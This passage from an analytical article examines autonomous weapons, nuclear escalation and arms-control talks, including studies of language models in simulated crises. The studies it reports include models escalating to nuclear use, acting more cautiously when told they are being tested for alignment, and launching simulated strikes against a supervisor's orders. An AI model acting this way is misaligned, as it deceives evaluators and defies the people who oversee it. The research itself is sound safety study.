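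Governments have mostly repeated these positions since then. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026, including the part about informing the president. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. China called for human control of all relevant weapons in November 2025. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, a principle Pakistan also supports. The survey includes no statement from North Korea or Israel.

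The United Nations General Assembly has also passed a resolution on the subject, proposed in 2025 by six countries without nuclear weapons, according to CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). The resolution warned that AI in nuclear command systems could weaken human control and distort decisions, but resolutions of this kind don't bind the nuclear powers.

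The promises have some value, since a government that automated its launch decisions would have to break its promise or explain why it didn't apply. But there is no agreed definition of human control, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put it into practice or enforce it. The promises also don't specify how many minutes a person must have or what they must be able to check, so a leader with three minutes and a single screen would formally be in control.

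An article in War on the Rocks argues that preventing AI from taking over nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) likewise argues that the fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. The dangers described above largely support this view. A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions doesn't stop a state from tracking a rival's submarines with drones or attacking a satellite that also warns of nuclear missiles. It would also permit Poseidon and launch on warning, as long as a person ordered the launch.

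Horowitz expects countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to be the least willing to accept firm limits, because they have the most to gain from automatic launch. Pakistan's support for the principle counts slightly against this, although a statement of support commits it to little. A stronger test would be whether Pakistan, or any other nuclear power, agreed to limits that changed how its forces operate.

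## What do war games and experiments show about escalation?

Researchers study how leaders and machines would behave in a crisis by asking people to act out invented ones. Since 2024 they have also given the leaders' roles to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Few of these exercises include fast autonomous weapons, so most test only one part of the argument about escalation.

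### Players with fast machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports the closest test of the flash war argument. In their war game, the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. Leaders might therefore loosen their control to look determined, and then have less time to stop an accident.

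The game only partly supported Leys's worry that allies would doubt a country that sent robots instead of troops. Crewed forces seemed to deter better, but replacing them with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and these findings come from one game. A single game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but this one can't establish that speed caused the escalation because there is no matching game with slower machines to compare it with.

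*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. CSIS randomly varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, regardless of the rival's level of AI adoption.

The RAND and CSIS results can both be true, because in RAND's game the machines' own speed caused trouble, while CSIS tested whether a rival's AI changes what people plan to do. The CSIS result is some evidence that leaders won't panic merely because a rival has better AI, though simulations like these could miss a modest effect.

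### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Military officers seem much less inclined to retaliate when an attack destroys a drone than when it destroys an aircraft with people aboard. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this with 28 people who had military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Acting as an American planning cell, each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. The scenario was the same for every team, except that four teams lost an uncrewed Predator and three lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four.

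All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an officer on one of them said, "The gloves are off." None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one of these teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still worried that Katunia would attack again if they did nothing.

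The pattern is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven games. If three of the seven teams would have ordered strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if 53 percent of such teams would order strikes after losing a drone, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no strikes in four games.

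Leys predicted that drones would make crises more frequent but less dangerous. The games support the prediction that crises would be less dangerous, but they can't show that this would outweigh the increase in their number. Lin-Greenberg also reports a war game in which players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones, which supports the prediction that crises would be more frequent. In a later book, Lin-Greenberg argues that drone incidents "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

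A survey of 158 American officers gave similar results. They chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike, and on average chose milder ones after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the pilot had survived, so deaths can't be the whole explanation.

Real incidents fit the pattern too. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, a month before it shot down the Russian bomber. Russia publicly ignored the drone's loss. After losing the bomber, it imposed sanctions and bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

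The drones in these games were unarmed and had remote pilots, so the results show how people react when someone destroys a machine. No team had to respond after an autonomous weapon killed the team's own sailors or soldiers. That case is more worrying for the risk of a flash war, and the reactions of teams that lost a crew suggest that the response could be severe.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

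*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the published version of the study of automated nuclear threats, compares two explicit Russian threats. In both, President Putin promises to use nuclear weapons if NATO sends missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one, he keeps the final decision, and in the other, a computer launches them automatically.

The researchers ran the experiment three times, with 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament later that year. In the first study, automation added 12.3 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat. It also raised the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 percent. But between 42 and 47 percent supported defying him, depending on the version they read.

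The first study stated starkly that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The other two dropped that sentence because a real system might include an override. The three studies' inconsistent results are one reason for caution. Another is that Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, so the experiment may overstate how well such a threat would work.

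### Giving the decisions to language models

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, all now obsolete. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, including negotiation and nuclear attack. A Stanford HAI policy brief describes the resulting escalation as difficult to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

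Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether ordinary users could reduce this escalation without retraining the model. They repeated the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran it ten times for each change they tested. Action scores ranged from −2 for a peace initiative to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
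|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. In a simplified case where the model picks one of two options, setting the temperature to T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A model that attacks 10 percent of the time at temperature 1 would attack about 1 percent of the time at 0.5, but one that attacks 60 percent of the time at temperature 1 would attack about 69 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, so it reduces escalation only if that answer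 is mild.

Asking the model to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times in the ten unmodified runs. Escalation still rose over the 14 days, but more slowly. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a careless set-up can make a model look more dangerous than it has to be. But if one added sentence can make a model escalate less, a different one could probably make it escalate more, and an anxious government might write it. The study covered only one model and didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals.

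### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, and each model played one of them against itself. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

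At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side step back only about a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the simulation. Gemini started one war deliberately, and the other two involved accidents. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one, and only that side knew it was a mistake. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an action just short of all-out war, and the accident turned it into all-out war. A similar accident during a diplomatic protest would have been much less likely to end in catastrophe.

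Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fear of a first strike or the possible fall of a regime, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios. A deadline here also meant a fixed last turn, not less time to think, and a player who knows which turn is last has no reason to worry about what would happen after it.

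Some scenarios encouraged escalation. In one, a rising power's opportunity might not come again, and the model playing that power cited this as a reason to press on. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and thinks the models' reasoning is more interesting than who won.

### One model, very different results

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use when they asked eight models to recommend actions to real countries. They collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and wording in 151 scenarios and asking every question five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 percent of its answers, but to threaten it in 8 to 22 percent.

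Payne's rate is higher partly because it is the share of games, rather than answers, that included a nuclear attack. The average game in the study involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. That is only half of Payne's rate, so the scenarios, the models and the need to respond to a rival probably account for the rest of the gap.

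At the other extreme, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models make the last move in a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The instructions promised that a nuclear attack would win at once without retaliation, and didn't mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
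|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one action to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent | Make one move that wins without retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, but a difference this large must come mostly from the set-up, so none of them is the model's rate of nuclear escalation.

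Smaller changes, such as the language of the prompt, can also affect how often a model launches. In Touchent's game, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. With English instructions and an order to reason in English, it launched in 93 percent. Ordering it to reason in Japanese instead reduced this to 37 percent. Language made little difference to the five models that launched almost every time.

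Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Jensen and colleagues found that all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Answers also varied by country. Nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. But Elbaum and Panter describe earlier tests by Jensen and other colleagues, which used different scenarios and models and found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

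Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average was about 21. Adding one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values cut this to about 7, and every model's average fell.

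The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 once it was added. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. A safety test that is identified as a test could therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be in use.

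### How is an adviser different from a weapon?

A language model that advises a government processes a description of a crisis and recommends a policy. Targeting software in a weapon uses radar or camera signals to determine whether something is a target. A ship's gun that fires at whatever fits its target profile does so without assessing credibility or national honour.

We therefore can't use the experiments with language models to estimate how often a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank, or how many shots a swarm will fire for each one it receives. Engineers would have to measure those rates by testing the weapons themselves. Language models also learn from human writing, including a great deal of Cold War strategy, which may be why they tend to make nuclear threats. A program trained on pictures of vehicles doesn't learn from that writing.

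These experiments can show how an AI adviser might influence the people who command the weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that even where governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, models may shape the assessments and options those humans see. An officer who trusts a model too readily, as some participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, might follow its advice to make a threat that the same model would have advised against the day before.

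The two kinds of software could also be combined. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence companies have built command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and have partnered with the makers of leading language models. If a language model decided when a swarm was allowed to fire, its behaviour in a crisis would directly affect whether weapons were used. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The study is a warning about giving such models control of weapons, but it doesn't show that existing targeting software would disobey orders.

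### Which findings hold up?

The best-supported finding is that people retaliate less for a lost machine than for a lost crew. War games, a survey and real incidents all support it. Players may be bolder in a war game than they would be in a crisis, because they face no real consequences. This makes the restraint of teams that lost drones more convincing as evidence, and the strikes ordered by other teams somewhat less convincing. Nearly all this evidence comes from Americans, however, and other armed forces might react differently.

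Nuclear threats also seem to fail often against both people and language models. Many British participants wanted to defy even an automated threat, and most of Payne's models responded to nuclear pressure by applying more pressure or keeping their position.

It is less clear whether models are more aggressive than people. Lamparth and colleagues compared the two directly in a war game between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, that study found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Models that recommend nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers don't look reckless, but nobody has put experts through the same 151 scenarios, so we can't tell whether 2 percent is high or low.

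The evidence about speed is the weakest. RAND's single game is the only exercise here in which fast machines caused the escalation. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, and Lin-Greenberg's drones flew at the same speed whether or not anyone retaliated. The flash war argument may still be right, but it depends much more on reasoning and a comparison with financial markets than on war experiments.

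### An experiment on machine speed

To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times and change only how fast the machines react. Both sides' weapons and firing rules would stay the same in every game, and the same false alarm would occur at the same moment. The weapons would exchange fire every two seconds in half the games and wait ten minutes between shots in the other half, so that players could step in after each one.

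The fast games would probably end with more damage, and players might escalate because of the damage alone. A second experiment could separate the effect of speed from the effect of damage by giving every team the same burning warship and the same number of dead. Half the teams would learn that machines had done it in 20 seconds, and the other half that machines had done it over several hours while commanders on both sides let the fighting continue. If the first group retaliated less, that would suggest that leaders can treat a very fast clash as an accident. If it retaliated as much or more, a flash war would be harder to contain.

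Experiments comparing slow and fast versions of a war game would have to be much larger than those so far. If 30 percent of teams escalated in the slow version and 60 percent in the fast one, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With four people per team, that is 320 players, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28.

Few officers have time to play as many war games as such experiments need. An article in War on the Rocks proposes running war games as controlled experiments with AI players that researchers have first calibrated. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, and researchers could then repeat the most important ones with people. But the models would have to match human players in the slow games before anyone relied on them for the fast ones. That will probably be difficult, because a single added sentence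 can change how the models play.

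## Which limits would contain a failure, and would rivals keep them?

Nobody has measured how much machine speed adds to the risk of war, but an army can still limit the damage from a faulty weapon. It can reduce the harm from each wrong attack, the number of attacks the weapon can make, or the time before someone stops it. It can also make a first wrong attack less likely or keep one fault from affecting a whole force, but each of these limits gives up some military advantage.

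| Limit | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Harm per wrong attack; objects the weapon could mistake for targets | The enemy can use vehicles that aren't on the list |
| Area | Wrong targets within reach | Real targets outside the area escape |
| Duration | Wrong targets met on each flight | More flights for the same coverage |
| Pause after a set number of attacks | Wrong attacks before a person looks | The weapon may stop in the middle of a battle |
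| Self-deactivation | Time a lost weapon stays dangerous | Some weapons shut down while still useful |
| Human approval | Chance of a wrong attack; speed of attack | Needs a working link and time to decide |
| Shut-off within physical reach | Time a weapon that ignores commands stays dangerous | The crew has to stay close |
| Varied software | Number of weapons that one fault affects | More programs to buy, maintain and learn |
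| Gradual deployment | Number of weapons in use before a fault appears | Delay |

A limit is useful only if it still works when the weapon fails. False satellite signals can defeat software that keeps a drone inside a permitted area, but a small fuel tank would still limit how far the drone could fly.

Governments already require by law that a much simpler weapon deactivate itself. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 percent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, usually a battery that runs flat, must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the first mechanism fails in 1 mine in 10 and the two are independent, the backup can fail in only 1 in 100.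 The United States and Russia have both joined the protocol, so they have accepted exact numerical limits on a weapon that no one supervises.

A shut-off switch within reach has a smaller effect. The crew of a Phalanx can cut the gun's power by hand even if its software doesn't respond. But the gun fires about 75 rounds a second and holds about 1,550, so it can empty its magazine in roughly 20 seconds. Someone who needs a minute to reach the switch can only prevent the gun from firing again after a reload.

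Gradual deployment can reveal a fault in the first weapons before the rest are in use. Suppose all copies of a drone share a fault that appears, on average, once in 1,000 days of use. An army that flies ten drones for a month has a 26 percent chance of seeing it. A second month with 100 drones raises the chance to 96 percent, before the army sends out the other 900. But this works only for faults that appear by chance. An enemy who has discovered a fault may wait to exploit it until the whole force is in use.

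### The worst case for one patrol drone

Several limits together can make the worst case much less severe. For example, an armed drone might patrol a disputed coast for 24 hours with eight missiles, free to attack any vessel or radar that its software classes as hostile. On each patrol it passes 60 harmless objects that could confuse it, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking each one. In the worst case, all eight missiles hit crowded boats by mistake, and each kills 20 people.

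The table adds limits one at a time. It assumes that only 30 of the 60 objects look like radars, and that a missile aimed at one of those kills at most five people.

| Limits in force | Most wrong attacks | Most deaths | Chance of any wrong attack per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 160 | 5.8% |
| Radars only | 8 | 40 | 3.0% |
| + flights of 4 hours instead of 24 | 8 | 40 | 0.5% |
| + a pause after two attacks | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |
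| + human approval that stops nine mistakes in ten | 2 | 10 | 0.05% |

The four-hour limit achieves less than it appears to in the table. The army now needs six flights to watch the coast all day, and together they pass the same 30 objects as one long flight, so without human approval the chance of a wrong attack is still about 3 percent a day. The army does gain a chance to inspect the drone and its records after each landing.

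The pause doesn't contain a fault shared across a fleet either. If 50 drones have the same fault, they can make 100 wrong attacks before they have all stopped. If the army runs them on five unrelated programs, with ten drones on each, one fault can cause at most 20 wrong attacks. Commanders could also order every drone to hold fire after the first mistake, if the drones can still receive the order.

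The last column matters most in a crisis, because one missile may be enough to start the fighting. Restricting the drone to radars saves civilian lives, but a rival would treat the loss of a radar as an act of war. It would be safer to keep the drone far enough from the border that it can't reach any of the rival's radars.

### What should a weapon do when it loses its link?

Human approval and remote shut-off depend on a working communications link, so designers have to choose in advance what a weapon does if it loses that link. With a fail-safe setting, the weapon stops attacking and returns, lands or disables itself. With a fail-dangerous setting, it continues its mission and may keep attacking. With a fail-deadly setting, the loss of the link itself triggers an attack.

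An enemy can stop a fail-safe weapon with a jammer, which may cost far less than the weapon. Jamming a fail-dangerous weapon doesn't stop the attack, but the owner can't stop it either while the weapon is jammed. A fail-deadly weapon may deter an enemy from jamming, for the same reason that Schelling's automatic threats might deter an attack.

A fail-deadly setting is risky because links often fail without enemy interference. Suppose an army flies 200 drones a day and each has a 1 in 50 chance of losing its link because of weather, terrain or a broken part. On an average day, the army would lose contact with four drones, and under a fail-deadly setting all four would attack.

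The best choice depends on whether a war is under way. Before one starts, a government loses little if a drone flies home without firing, but it could lose a great deal if the drone attacks a rival by mistake. During a war, a drone that turns back whenever the enemy jams it may be useless. A government could therefore reasonably use fail-safe settings in peacetime and in crises, and allow fail-dangerous ones only over a known battlefield. But a government that expects war within hours will be tempted to switch early, and its rival can't see the change.

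As a compromise, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets after they lose their communications link, but lets them finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

The war in Ukraine shows how much this compromise can preserve. Kateryna Bondar, the analyst who commented on the Zaporizhzhia strike, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance raises the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Commanders will be reluctant to give that up, because it would let an army use one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

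Most of this gain doesn't require a drone to select its own target. Jamming is often worst close to the target, where the defenders keep their jammers. A pilot can choose a vehicle from a kilometre away, and software can keep the drone on course after the pilot loses the video feed. The drone remains semi-autonomous because a person chose that vehicle.

Armies face pressure to go further when jamming covers the whole approach. The pilot then loses the video feed before any target has appeared, so only a drone that selects its own target can attack. An army that kept a rule against new targets would have to give up almost the entire mission.

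Some armies keep a person in control despite jamming by steering drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds in flight. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so a person can approve the attack up to the last second. But the spool adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag or break. This makes it a good substitute for autonomy near the front line, but not for strikes far behind it.

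Limits are also weakening for reasons other than jamming. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) sees a recent trend towards looser constraints on where armed forces use autonomous weapons and on which targets. It also mentions swarms and the use of AI in targeting. Rules that assume a narrow defensive role, such as protecting a ship from missiles, may soon cover only a small share of these weapons.

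### What do existing rules require?

The American directive is more specific about procedure than about the weapons themselves. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, or stop or request further instructions, but the directive gives no figures for the time or area.

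A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, agreeing to test military AI and autonomous systems thoroughly and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

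Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* as a joint project of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In their view, the main problem is that something in the environment triggers the attack, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. They recommend combining limits on the weapon with human supervision and control over the surroundings. For example, a navy might warn shipping to leave an area before it releases an autonomous weapon there. The warning can protect fishing crews who hear it, but a rival's warship has no duty to leave.

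The Red Cross now wants a treaty with two rules that go beyond existing law. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Tanks seldom switch to civilian use, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. The ban on targeting people would also protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom software may fail to recognise.

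These two rules would do much to protect civilians but little for stability between nuclear powers. Warships and radars are military objectives by nature, so a weapon could comply with both rules and still start a war by sinking a rival's destroyer. Limits on area, duration and the number of attacks address that danger more directly.

All three of those limits appear in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. The December 2025 version advised states to:

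- restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks
- keep each weapon within a defined perimeter
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning during use
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself

This is close to the case for bounded autonomy, but the draft was provisional and said only that states "should" take these measures. Nobody had agreed on maximum durations or distances. A state could also satisfy the last point with a timer alone, even if no one could recall the weapon before the timer ran out. The mine protocol is much stricter because it sets limits in days and failure rates.

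By the summer of 2026, the draft no longer restricted attacks to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked governments to restore that rule. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text didn't reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations.

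Even the report's definition is open to dispute. It covers a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition might cover a sensor merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

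The reference to death may cause a different problem for stability. A system that could only disable satellites might fall outside the definition because it kills nobody. Yet an attack on a satellite that warns of nuclear missiles could be far more dangerous than many attacks that do kill.

### Would a five-second minimum help?

In April 2026 ARI proposed that the US Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defensive systems that have to react at once. ARI wants human approval to be the norm, with fully autonomous attacks as exceptions for particular missions.

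ARI's case for acting soon is about politics as much as safety. Once the Pentagon has bought a weapon, companies and units come to depend on it, and commanders adapt their plans to it. Adding a human check afterwards is harder than requiring one before the purchase. A law would also survive a change of defence secretary, whereas a directive might not.

Five seconds is very short. An operator who takes the minimum each time could approve 12 attacks a minute. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, and still got it wrong because they had nothing to check the machine's classification against. Operators therefore need independent information as well as a minimum time. ARI presents the five seconds as a floor, and argues that people with less time can only rubber-stamp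 the machine's choice.

The exceptions may matter more than the number. The law would probably not have protected the Tornado's crew, because the Patriot battery fired in self-defense at what looked like an incoming missile. Commanders would also be most likely to waive the rule under pressure, and an unintended attack is especially dangerous in a crisis. Congress could reduce this problem by making each waiver expire after a few days and requiring a report on it.

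Military critics can object that the rule would handicap American forces. A drone that has lost its link can't give anyone the required five seconds, so every long-range mission through jamming would need a waiver. If a rival's drones had no such rule, they would keep attacking while American ones turned back. This objection is serious in a war but much weaker on a peacetime patrol.

ARI's other proposal might prevent more accidents. Before winning a contract, a company would have to show that its system was robust, explainable and open to human oversight. It would also have to supply a standard document describing the system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. Known but neglected defects contributed to several of the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns, so forcing buyers to examine such defects early could save lives. The document would be valuable to spies, though, because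 an enemy could learn from the failure modes how to defeat the weapon.

### What happened in Geneva in November 2026?

An American law would not bind other countries, and the main attempt at an international one stalled in November 2026. In 2023, the CCW's members asked their expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), but they did not promise a treaty. Their review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next.

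By early September, more than 70 governments supported using the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to begin negotiations.

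Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Because the CCW decides by consensus, either could block a mandate that nearly everyone else wanted.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank in closed talks. Løvold favours a treaty and criticises the result, but the successive wordings in the article are specific. The October proposals come from an earlier article, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

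| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early October | Draft a protocol in 2027, with 25 days of negotiations (the seven countries) |
| 23 October | Draft a protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations a year (Peru's ambassador) |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
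| Final decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, according to Jurist. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the group's task is now to produce an instrument rather than only elements of one, but any member can still block the text or its legal force. The new mandate will therefore achieve little unless Russia and the United States change their positions by 2028.

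Governments may also agree on wording but interpret it differently. When the expert group finished its report in September, Turkey said the report's references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that the report shouldn't become the basis for a binding treaty.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this with the 1997 treaty, after the CCW had produced only partial limits. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia.

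This precedent is more encouraging for the protection of civilians than for strategic stability. A treaty among willing states can reduce the number of weapons in use and discourage their sale, but it can't prevent a clash between American, Russian and Chinese machines if those countries don't join. The departures also suggest that states may abandon even a well-established limit when they feel threatened by a neighbour that never accepted it.

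### What can inspectors check?

Even if the major powers agreed to limits, each would still need to know whether the others were keeping them. New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and limited things that inspectors could count, such as missiles and bombers. Inspectors could also count a drone's missiles or measure its fuel tank, but they couldn't tell by looking whether it waits for human approval.

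Governments would be reluctant to show inspectors the code, since an enemy who has read it can look for weaknesses. They could instead offer a digital fingerprint, a short number that is computed from the code and changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could use the fingerprint to confirm that a drone runs the same version as before. But they would first have to know that this version was acceptable, and the owner could install another after they left.

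The time a state would need to undo a limit therefore matters. A workshop that could fit larger fuel tanks to 50 drones a day would need 20 days to convert 1,000. Random checks might catch the work under way. If 50 of the 1,000 drones already had illegal tanks, inspectors who examined 20 at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. A software update could remove an approval requirement from all 1,000 in an hour, too quickly for inspectors to catch on any schedule.

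Physical limits are thus harder for a fault to defeat and easier for a rival to check, but they do not adapt to circumstances. A small fuel tank that keeps a drone away from a rival's coast in peacetime also keeps it away when the drone's owner has to fight there.

Investigators might be able to verify human control after an attack, even if nobody can do so beforehand. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack and of the person who controlled it, and share a digital fingerprint of the record so that nobody could change it later without being detected. After a disputed strike, a government could open the record to support its claim that the strike was an accident. This would help in the situation Leys describes, where two governments can't find out why their machines fought. But it wouldn't stop an owner from recording a false approval.

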